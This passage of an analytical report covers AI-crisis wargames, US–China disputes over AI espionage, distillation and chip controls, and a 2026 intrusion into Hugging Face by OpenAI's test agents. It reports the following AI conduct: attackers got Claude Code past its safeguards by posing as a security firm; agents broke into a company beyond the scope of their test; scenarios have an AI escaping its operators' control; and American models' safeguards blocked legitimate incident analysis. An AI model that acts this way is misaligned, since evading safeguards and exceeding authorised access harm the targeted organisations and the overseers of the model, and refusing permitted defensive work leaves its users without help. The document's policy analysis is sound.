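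Steps that make sense whoever the culprit is can still alarm a suspect. If the United States secured its military command networks and cut off data centres while accusing nobody, Chinese officials might think it was preparing to strike. The players' list of these no-regret steps was entirely domestic. They asked for a back channel to China only to deal with a rogue AI, but the channel would also be useful in the first week, when Washington would want to ask what Beijing knew and Beijing, if innocent, would want to deny involvement.

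### When the AI is Chinese

RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise also leaves the culprit uncertain, but the AI in it belongs to China. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about the exercise, describes six sessions in 2025 in which RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials again played the Principals Committee. American intelligence learns that China has an AI system called LING MAO, which can analyse, write and repair software. As LING MAO comes online, the United States starts losing its long-standing access to Chinese networks, because the system is fixing the weaknesses that American spies had used.

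Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications, and Taiwan suffers severe disruption as a typhoon approaches. The evidence points to Beijing, but the Chinese state may not have ordered the attacks. The AI may have escaped its operators' control, or somebody else may be exploiting the confusion.

Many players reportedly argued for sabotaging LING MAO or for using the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared. Some suggested stealing the model. Several described the situation as "use it or lose it" because they feared a lasting shift in the balance of power, which they thought justified risking retaliation. The players took these positions even though they never learned who was behind the attacks and lacked reliable intelligence on what LING MAO could do and how advanced comparable American models were.

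In Robot Insurgency, uncertainty about the culprit made players ask for better attribution, and the possibility of a rogue AI made them want China's help. Cyber Surprise included the same possibility, and RAND lists the game among its loss-of-control scenarios in *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*, a synthesis of 26 games. But the newsletter reports only sabotage and theft as responses, with no approach to Beijing. The newsletter's summary is short and written by an enthusiast for technological growth, so it may leave out more cautious suggestions.

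Blame probably doesn't explain this eagerness to escalate. The players' strongest motive was the loss of an advantage, which China had caused by repairing its own software, a plainly defensive act. A security dilemma can arise without any incident when one state's safety comes at its rival's expense. RAND now has a separate game, described in *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), to study when either country might attack the other's AI programme to slow it down.

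Two Moonshots, another RAND exercise, has no attack to blame on anyone. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs in which players learned that China would spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks, within 12 months. An American company then claimed to have reached it already and asked for government support. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasised the safety risks were willing to give up some advantage for an entente, or understanding, with China.

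All these players had the same facts, so they differed because of what they already believed about the technology. This fits the worked game and suggests that an AI disaster could lead to cooperation mainly by persuading people in the "falling behind" camp that the hazard is real. Robot Insurgency can't show whether that would happen, because Smith and colleagues did not record players' views on AI safety before the exercise.

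China is openly the villain in the games covered by RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, which were played in seven sessions between June 2025 and April 2026. In the story, a Chinese propaganda campaign exploits Americans' worries about AI and jobs, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to reach a judgement in time because protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage were hard to tell apart. *Infinite Potential* recommends that the United States and its allies attribute such campaigns jointly and coordinate more closely on export controls. Its main recommendations include no equivalent of Robot Insurgency's back channel to China. This difference is what one would expect if the culprit determines the remedy, though the recommendations are RAND's and may not all have come from the players.

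### Accidents and criminals

Knowing that an incident was accidental doesn't settle the remedy either. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten exercises with 119 participants, far more than in Robot Insurgency. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players disagreed over whether it was more useful to restrict AI models or to concentrate on particular threat actors. Restricting models suits the shared-hazard reading, concentrating on threat actors suits the hostile-act reading, and the scenario supported both. The players' highest priority was better surveillance and early warning of disease, which would help no matter who had made the virus.

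In Europe, RAND researchers ran exercises in which the government itself was partly to blame. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, describe sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' own government had funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. Acting against the developer meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a national champion. Officials also had to rely on the company's own assessment of the risks.

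If FlowGPT had been used to damage a neighbouring country's hospitals, the neighbour could reasonably complain of negligence, and the home government would have a strong reason to talk about the criminals instead. The European players also debated whether to share intelligence about the threat only with trusted partners or more widely, including with potential adversaries. They found international negotiations too slow to help during the crisis, so they wanted arrangements that governments could activate quickly. Later in the exercise, a rival model with similar abilities and few safeguards became free for anyone to download and run. The government then lost its leverage over FlowGPT's developer, so identifying the company responsible would have helped much less.

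### Certainty, deaths and Taiwan

Exercises about ordinary cyberattacks show what players do when the suspect is always a state. Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri (2025) ran three for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and reported them in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*. Senior experts from government, industry and research again played the Principals Committee.

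| Suspect | Attack and deaths | Certainty about the culprit | Wider crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Power cut in midwinter, a few indirect deaths | Very low, with private security firms disagreeing | Russia renews its offensive in Ukraine |
| China | Poisoned water in Chicago, thousands ill and some dead | Low | China imposes a quarantine on Taiwan |
| Iran | Breach of the Hoover Dam, thousands dead | High | Renewed fighting in the region |

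Uncertainty about the culprit made players in the Russian and Chinese games slower to retaliate, as it did the survey respondents. In the Russian game, players also worried about justifying force to allies. Some were still ready to accuse Russia publicly before the evidence was complete, because they feared that waiting would encourage Moscow. Against Iran, players immediately wanted military strikes. They used the word "kinetic", meaning physical force, 20 times in that game, compared with six in the Chinese game and two in the Russian one. But the Iranian game had the firmest evidence, the most deaths and the weakest opponent, and any of the three could explain why players wanted strikes.

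The Chinese game gives the sceptics some support. The evidence against China was weak, but its move against Taiwan seemed to ease the players' doubts about who had poisoned Chicago's water. Taiwan comes up 50 times in the transcript and Chicago 11 times. One player urged the others not to overreact before they were certain. Still, the group seems to have blamed China largely because of the surrounding crisis, as one would expect from Rid and Buchanan's account of attribution.

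Harding and colleagues also asked whether the attacker's intent mattered, which the players hadn't raised themselves. In all three games, most players said it didn't. In the Chinese game, the player acting as director of the NSA wondered whether the attackers had only meant to make people ill. The chief of staff replied that anyone who puts lye in drinking water knows that people will die, and called it an act of war. In Robot Insurgency, players wanted to know whether an attack was accidental, whereas in the CSIS games somebody had certainly attacked the United States and the doubt was about how much harm they meant to do. The chief of staff's reasoning could still easily extend to AI, since a government that let dangerous agents run loose also "should have known". If enough people died, officials might treat negligence as a hostile act.

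Economic penalties played a small part in these games. Players most often discussed using them against China, but only a quarter proposed any in their written answers. They recognised that sanctions on China would hurt Americans too, and cared more about protecting Taiwan. Americans in surveys are much keener on sanctions. Governments may therefore turn to export controls over months and years, which a two-hour exercise set in the first days of a crisis would tend to miss.

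### What a controlled exercise would need

None of these exercises isolates the effect of blame. RAND compared four runs of one story, without a control group, and every run ended with the same culprit. Cyber Surprise differs from Robot Insurgency in the AI's nationality, but also in the lost spying access and the attack on Taiwan. Harding and colleagues say they would like to run more games that vary deaths, attribution and the opponent's strength separately. Smith and colleagues designed Robot Insurgency to emphasise loss of control, and they plan to run it again with new options, such as a tool that quickly identifies the attacker. The new run would show whether faster attribution helps, but a fair test of blame also needs a run in which the tool identifies China as the attacker.

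A controlled version would keep the 26 deaths, the week's delay and the state of relations over Taiwan the same for every group. As in the survey experiment proposed for the fictional blackout, the organisers would randomly assign each group a finding of hostile act, negligence or shared hazard. Each group would decide on the three remedies in that survey, as well as military mobilisation and an incident channel. A fourth set of groups could receive no finding, to show what people do while the cause is still disputed.

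Because players influence one another, each group counts as one observation. Suppose 30% of groups would propose joint limits after one finding and 70% after another, which is a very large effect. The organisers would need about 24 groups per finding to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Testing three findings would take 72 groups, or 864 people at 12 players each. RAND's 26 loss-of-control games took nine months, so at that pace the experiment would last about two years.

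A smaller design would give players the finding at the start and have them vote privately before anybody speaks. Each player would then count as a separate observation, and 97 players per finding would be enough to detect a rise from 40% to 60%. Testing all three findings would take 291 people, or about 25 games. The groups could then discuss the finding and vote again, which would show whether talking to colleagues makes officials more or less cautious.

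In *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, Booth and Reddie (2026) describe two wargames they built for experiments of this kind, designed to collect data from large numbers of plays. Signal is about nuclear weapons and escalation, and Tantalus is about deterrence in cyberspace. They point out that a game lets researchers watch a player prepare to attack, receive a threat and change their mind, which historians almost never see. Researchers could also watch a player who was about to blame China and then held back. But there are few former deputy secretaries to recruit, so an experiment this large would probably have to include many players who have never advised a president.

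Adding more American players would still leave out China's side. The participant lists for Robot Insurgency include no Chinese officials, so the players could only guess whether Beijing would help. CSIS's *Red Kraken* has an AI system play China, drawing on Chinese military doctrine and past hacking linked to China. The system may be a reasonable stand-in for an attacker, but it can't show how Chinese leaders would respond to a false accusation. A Chinese group could play the two weeks of Robot Insurgency from China's side. Washington would accuse China of killing 26 Americans and send ships towards Taiwan in the first week, then ask for its help in shutting down the agents in the second.

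## AI-enabled spying, model copying and chip smuggling blamed on China, 2025–2026

Between November 2025 and December 2026, American companies and officials accused Chinese state hackers of using an American model to spy, Chinese laboratories of training their models on the outputs of American ones, and middlemen of sending restricted Nvidia chips to China through Southeast Asia. Nobody died in any of these cases, and only the spying accusation directly blamed the Chinese state.

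Washington was already controlling chip exports to China and changed the controls several times in these months. It loosened them soon after the spying report, and tightened them a year later after a scandal about chips that officials had been investigating since 2024. If blaming a rival led to export controls, we would expect Washington to have tightened them after each accusation.

### Spying with Claude

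In September 2025 Anthropic's threat intelligence team, which looks for misuse of the company's models, detected a cyber espionage campaign. That November the team published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, a version of Anthropic's Claude model that can run commands and operate other programs.

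According to State of AI's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?*, the hackers went after roughly 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and the model did 80 to 90% of the work. They got past its safeguards by posing as a security firm testing defences. People still chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as using stolen passwords. Only some of the break-ins succeeded, partly because the model made things up, for example claiming to have passwords that didn't work.

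SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reported that Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state group with "high confidence". A security firm investigating a break-in mostly sees what the intruder left on the victim's machines, but a model provider can also read the attackers' instructions to the model. That should make their aims easier to establish than Rid and Buchanan expect for ordinary intrusions. But the instructions don't show who the attackers worked for, and Anthropic didn't publish whatever connected the accounts to the Chinese state. Its report also left out the internet addresses and file signatures that such reports usually list so that other companies can look for the same intruder, and security researchers complained that they could not check its claims.

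The 80 to 90% figure is Anthropic's estimate, and it depends on what counts as work, because scanning a network takes many more steps than deciding to steal from it. Anthropic also has an interest in the subject, since it sells AI for cyber defence and supports AI regulation. When Senator Chris Murphy responded to the report by demanding that Congress regulate AI urgently, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that people who wanted to regulate open models out of existence were playing him. But the report also embarrassed Anthropic, whose safeguards had failed, so its self-interest isn't a clear reason to doubt the figure.

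Murphy treated the attack more as a shared hazard than as a hostile act. When a company told him that a Chinese state group had attacked American organisations, he concluded that American AI needed rules. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify, which led to a hearing that December. State of AI lists congressional letters and agency briefings among the results, but no emergency debate at the UN or NATO. Chinese officials gave their usual answer that China opposes hacking.

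Export controls would have done little about this campaign, because the hackers used a model running on computers that Anthropic used and didn't need their own chips. The obvious remedy was to close their accounts. Some of the targets were companies, so the campaign might have broken the 2015 pledge on trade secrets, but only if the hackers meant to help Chinese firms, which nobody has shown.

On 8 December, less than four weeks after the report, Trump announced that the United States would let Nvidia sell China its H200, a powerful AI chip a generation behind the company's best. The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, put this into effect on 13 January. Under its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), officials would consider applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case,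 subject to security requirements. Nvidia had lobbied for such sales for months, so the espionage report didn't cause the change, but it didn't prevent it either.

### Copying American models

The copying dispute is about distillation, in which a laboratory sends a strong model a very large number of questions, records the answers, ideally with the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American companies object when competitors distill their models, which their terms of service forbid.

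In February 2026 OpenAI told the House committee on competition with China that DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, was still distilling American models and that people linked to it had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, and about 150,000, or about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

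Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, details of the requests and information from other companies. This is decent evidence of who asked the questions, but weaker evidence of what the laboratories did with the answers, because Anthropic could not see their training data. It is harder still to establish how much distillation contributed to a model's abilities, since a laboratory also needs good engineers, other data and a lot of computing power.

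The US government took up the complaint, and in April the State Department warned allies about Chinese distillation. In July Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, drew accusations too, and American officials reportedly considered investigating and sanctioning Chinese AI companies. On 8 September the NSA and other agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). By then Anthropic's own list of accused Chinese laboratories had grown to seven. EconoTimes noted that these disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

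China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reports that a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the July threats by calling the accusations unfounded and an example of "AI hegemony". The ministry argued that Chinese models had come out at about the same time as the leading American ones, that some led the world in certain fields, and that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. It also cited nearly 200 American start-ups that had asked Washington not to cut off their access to open Chinese models.

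The point about release dates is weak, because a laboratory can start distilling an American model on the day it comes out, or use an older one. The point about a double standard is stronger. If distilling a competitor's model is normal in the industry, the American complaint is mostly about fake accounts and broken terms of service, which is a real grievance but much less serious than the theft of a secret file. The ministry is an interested party, though, and it didn't measure how much American companies had gained, just as the American side didn't measure the gains of Chinese companies.

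Distillation also became an argument for the chip controls. Anthropic said that restricting chips limits both the training of Chinese models and the scale at which laboratories can distil American ones. It also warned that a distilled copy may lack the original's safeguards, so it could help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks anywhere. In principle, this shared risk is a reason for governments to agree on safeguards for all powerful models, but Anthropic used it to argue for keeping chips from China.

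### What the October sanctions punished

In October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on Chinese companies over stolen AI secrets. AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the State Department announced them on 19 October against five entities connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. The sanctions came six weeks after the advisory on distillation but were separate from the penalty that officials had been considering in July.

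Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files about Google's AI technology to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the trial evidence summarised in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up, then founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Police arrested him in March 2024, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage.

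The judge later threw out the espionage convictions because, according to the Vietnamese newspaper report *Mỹ trừng phạt 5 thực thể Trung Quốc* (Hà Nội Mới), there was not enough evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. He received a year in prison, and the Justice Department is appealing against the judge's decision. Prosecutors had pointed to his application to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government, in which he said he would help China reach internationally competitive computing power. Whether the accused was working for the state was also the hard question in the Estonian and SolarWorld cases, and here a court has so far found that he was not.

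The sanctions didn't depend on whether a state was involved. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, in force since January 2023, requires penalties for foreigners who take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets. Besides Zhisuan, the State Department listed the venture firm MiraclePlus, two of its funds, and a company that one of the funds owns. It said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a share. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan and said Washington had not contacted it beforehand, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

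The Treasury put the five on a list it uses for penalties short of a full asset freeze. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt. None of the laboratories accused of distillation was among the five.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied that its companies' achievements had "nothing to do with the so-called stealing of trade secrets". The same day, it protested against a separate American order that federal civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI products. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported both complaints together, which may have added to the confusion about what the sanctions were for. The order arguably mattered more than the sanctions because it affected the whole Chinese industry, but its stated reason was national security, not copying.

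### Renting chips and smuggling them

Chinese companies could get access to restricted American chips by having them smuggled into China, which was plainly illegal, or by renting time on them in another country, which seemed to be legal.

The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains how chip renting grew. As the United States restricted sales to China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips. The October 2023 rules barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but they didn't expressly cover selling computing time to such an entity. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that a company providing computing capacity was not exporting anything. BIS also supported a bill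 to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that authority.

Evidence of smuggling is strongest in criminal cases. On 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 sales, federal prosecutors in Texas revealed that a local company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The Megaspeed case, which involves a Singapore-based data-centre company with facilities in Malaysia, changed the politics, but the allegations in it are still unproven.

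The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports what followed. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company. American agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation. Singapore and Malaysia said they were also investigating whether servers or chips sent through Malaysia had gone on elsewhere.

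Megaspeed told NPR that its business was lawful and that it had hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation (*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026). American media reported that intelligence officials suspected a former Megaspeed executive of working for China, but neither NPR nor Agence France-Presse (AFP) could verify this. If the suspicion is correct, the Chinese state was involved in some way, but the allegation that chips were diverted doesn't depend on it.

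The story became a scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid scrutiny of his links to that executive. Nvidia later reinstated him. On 3 December he told a congressional hearing that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to Gulf News' *Beijing hits back at Washington's chip export restrictions*. His testimony supports the general charge but doesn't show who was responsible.

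### The rule of 16 November

The Bureau of Industry and Security released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November, and the rule took effect three days later. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

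"Significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its calculations. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that share their work. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, at 16,000 units each, according to an estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

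DeepSeek said it trained its December 2024 V3 model on 2,048 chips of a similar speed, using about 2.8 million chip-hours. On 750 chips, the same run would take about 3,700 hours (2.8 million ÷ 750), or about five months. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough computing power without a licence to train, slowly, a model like those of two years earlier, but not a current leading model, which takes far more.

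A data centre that was already selling more than the limit to such customers has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users. It also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting requirements. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls.

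BIS called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and now claims that renting out chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster call its claims about past deals contestable. If BIS is right, many Southeast Asian data centres were breaking American law while BIS was still advising that computing services were not covered. Smuggling was illegal under any interpretation, but the accusation of evasion against companies that only rented chips relies partly on a new interpretation of an old rule.

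### Which measures the accusations caused

Chip controls began before any of these accusations, and some of the later measures had been in preparation for a long time.

| Date | American measure | Relation to the accusations |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips sold to China | Earlier than all of them |
| October and November 2023 | Tighter limits, and licences for sales to Chinese companies' overseas units | Earlier than all of them |
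| January 2026 | Easier review for the H200 and similar chips | Looser, two months after the espionage report |
| May 2026 | Guidance that the 2023 rule covers Chinese companies' units abroad | Clarified an existing rule |
| October 2026 | Sanctions over Ding's theft | Followed a prosecution begun in 2024 |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that rent to Chinese companies | In preparation by August, issued days after the Nvidia scandal |

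The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates the licence requirement for overseas units to 17 November 2023. The Biden administration had also planned a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but Trump's officials refused to enforce it and the November rule formally cancelled it. This history mostly supports the sceptical view that suspicion of China, which both parties share, had been producing controls for four years and needed no new incident, though that view doesn't explain why the controls loosened in between.

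Work on the remote-access rule began well before the scandal. A small group of officials was preparing it by 28 August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*. The House had passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler with a similar aim in January. On 12 November, after Huang's troubles became public, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule was nearly ready and could help the department answer its critics. The rule came out four days later.

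The government was also divided over the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This is unusual wording for an agency's press release, and WilmerHale reads it as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all. The scandal probably helped the rule's supporters win and may have made the rule stricter. Morrison Foerster notes that the industry had generally expected some parts of it but not others.

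By November, the government had been investigating Megaspeed for two years, and only the publicity was new. GZERO Media, which publishes political analysis, reports that Trump had learned of the suspicions about the former executive in autumn 2025 and did not act. In the meantime, his administration approved the H200 sales. GZERO Media argues that the administration ignored its China hawks because it wanted to keep the AI boom going and improve relations with Beijing, until the scandal made the lax rules untenable. In Edwards and colleagues' model, public outcry makes silence a worse option. That seems to be roughly what happened, although most of the anger was about an American company and an American administration.

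The espionage report made a much clearer accusation against the Chinese state, but the public paid it less attention and chip controls offered no direct remedy. Officials already knew how to close the rental loophole. As a result, alleged smuggling by private middlemen led to a large restriction on China, while a hostile act by a state led to almost none. BIS still lists "coordinated cyber-espionage" and "algorithmic theft" among the dangers of letting rivals use advanced chips, so those accusations helped to justify the rule even if they didn't prompt it.

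### How China answered the controls

On 17 November, two days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, China's Ministry of Commerce said it would take countermeasures. It did not say what they would be, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*. China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of minerals that chip and weapons makers need. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a day after Washington extended its chip controls. In October 2025 it announced broad new limits on rare earth exports, soon after the United States extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of the listed companies.

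The truce of October 2025 suspended those measures. According to Tom's Hardware, it covers gallium, germanium and antimony until November 2027, but rare earths only until 10 January 2027. Beijing could retaliate by letting the rare-earth truce lapse. Trump backed down after Chinese retaliation in 2025, which suggests this would hurt. The risk of retaliation may also explain why the November rule was fairly mild in places, with case-by-case review and an exemption for shopping and social media. GZERO Media thought Washington had designed the rule to tighten controls without antagonising Beijing too much. On the day it came out, Trump defended the sale of less advanced chips as "a good thing, not a bad thing" (CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*).

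On 4 December, hours after Huang's testimony, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned against a "technological iron curtain". In the remarks Gulf News quotes, he criticised the controls but did not say whether anyone had smuggled chips.

### Do the controls help China's chipmakers?

Huang and Nvidia had long shared David Sacks's view that blocking sales pushes China into making its own chips. There is now some evidence of this. AFP's *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that executives at Tencent and Alibaba expect Chinese laboratories to rely increasingly on domestic chips. Alibaba says it is training its next generation of Qwen models on chips it designed, and DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei's. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, told AFP that the restrictions were "a huge boost" and had made everyone more determined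 to switch to domestic chips.

This evidence is limited, partly because executives and investors have reasons to sound confident about domestic chips, whether to please Beijing or to reassure shareholders. Training on Chinese chips has also been difficult. The press reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei chips and then gone back to Nvidia's for training. Alibaba and DeepSeek cannot have changed their training plans because of a rule only a few weeks old, so they must have been responding to the earlier controls, government pressure, or both. Beijing set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the American controls, and in 2025 its regulators discouraged purchases of some Nvidia chips that Washington allowed.

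GZERO Media argues, against Nvidia, that selling China more American chips would hardly have stopped it from investing in its own. Chinese companies already wanted American chips badly enough to have them smuggled, and China was still spending heavily on domestic ones. The export controls probably did speed up that investment, by guaranteeing customers to Chinese manufacturers whose chips were worse.

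The case for the controls is that they work in the short term. Chen called the short-term effect of the new rule and American companies' measures against distillation a "total lockdown". Zhang Yi of the research firm iiMedia expected acute pressure on training large models and building data centres. Companies that only use AI in their products felt little effect. Computing power is one of the few areas where the United States is clearly ahead; GZERO Media judges that China leads in electricity generation, open models and putting AI to use in industry.

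Much of the disagreement is therefore about when the decisive advances in AI will come. If they come within two or three years, delaying China now is worth a stronger Huawei in 2032. If they take fifteen years, the United States may be giving up its hold on the Chinese market for a short lead. Chip sales can't settle which timeline is right.

The choice also affects what the two governments could agree on later. A treaty limiting the training of powerful models would need a way to check who has how much computing power. The November rule requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers' identity and ownership, and senators are considering proposals to track chips. The resulting records could help verify a joint limit, although Washington wants them to exclude China. They would cover only chips from the American supply chain, so they would become less complete as Chinese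 laboratories switch to domestic chips.

### Limits in the same debate

The Chinese ministry's statements combine complaints with requests for talks. In July it asked for more dialogue on AI, and in October it urged Washington to "make good use of the China-U.S. AI dialogue mechanism", which the two presidents had agreed on in September. These requests don't propose a restriction that both countries would accept, and they come with a demand that the United States withdraw its measures first. It is hard to tell whether Beijing wants to use the dialogue to discuss dangerous AI, to complain again about chips, or quite possibly both. The American rule justifies the controls entirely by what hostile governments might do with advanced AI, such as developing weapons, spying and spreading disinformation. It doesn't mention the danger that a model might escape its developer's control.

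The nearest thing to a limit on the technology itself came from China. By December, according to Gulf News, Beijing had proposed controlling exports of Chinese AI tools that were trained on sensitive data and can be used for hacking. The United States had meanwhile loosened its own controls in one respect, when the November rule removed the Biden administration's export category for model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Like the American export controls, China's would be decided by one government and aimed at foreigners. But they would restrict a capability that worries both governments, and limit Chinese companies' own sales.

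## The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face and the US–China talks of 2026

The complaints about spying, copied models and smuggled chips were all directed at China, but the best-known AI incident of 2026 came from an American company. Between 9 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two months later the United States proposed that it and China warn each other about serious AI incidents, and before the end of September they agreed to set up a channel for this. The two countries had already agreed in May to hold talks on AI, so although the sequence resembles 1986, when fallout brought two rivals together, the attack can at most have influenced what the talks were about.

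### Five days without a culprit

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole intrusion. The company had told law enforcement and brought in outside investigators, but it named no suspect or country. It did not know which model had powered the agents. It thought someone might have bypassed the safeguards on a commercial model or used an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. Its best clue was that the agents seemed to run on software made for security research. This was consistent with the real explanation, a security test, but equally consistent with a criminal using the same software.

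Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, at first assumed that people were behind the attack, and spoke of the "initiating humans" in a 20 July interview with Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. The same day, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) noted that the company had not publicly attributed the attack. It mentioned state hackers only in a general remark that they and criminals were developing such tools. ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* described "days of speculation", but none of these accounts named a foreign government as a suspect.

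Hugging Face investigated the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, because the safeguards on American models had blocked its requests to analyse the attackers' commands. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, used this to argue against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese ones handled without trouble. "We're only making ourselves less competitive," he wrote. Delangue, whose business depends on open models, argued that defenders needed them. Before anyone knew who was responsible, both men had fitted the incident to views they already held, as the sceptics would expect.

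Sacks argued for something close to racing, but the administration he had left had recently done the opposite. In June, according to Forlini, it used export controls to block the distribution of two Anthropic models after reports that users could get around one model's cyber safeguards. Governments usually use export controls to hold back a rival, but here the administration used them to restrain an American company because of a hazard in the company's own product.

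The five days could have gone worse. Some of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so Hugging Face might easily have found that one of them was driving the agents. That would have been almost no evidence of who was running them, but the Americans in Jardine and colleagues' survey were more willing to retaliate against China than against an ally when the evidence was equally uncertain. It also helped that the damage was limited to some internal data and credentials. If the same agents had shut down a hospital, officials would have been under pressure to name a culprit by the second day.

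### How OpenAI came forward

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led the company to its agents' activity, which it connected to Hugging Face the next day. According to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), Reuters reported that OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face's disclosure.

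Hugging Face had records of more than 17,000 events and had reconstructed the attack in hours, but it still did not know whose agents were responsible, as Rid and Buchanan's account of attribution would suggest. OpenAI's own records and its willingness to disclose them settled the question.

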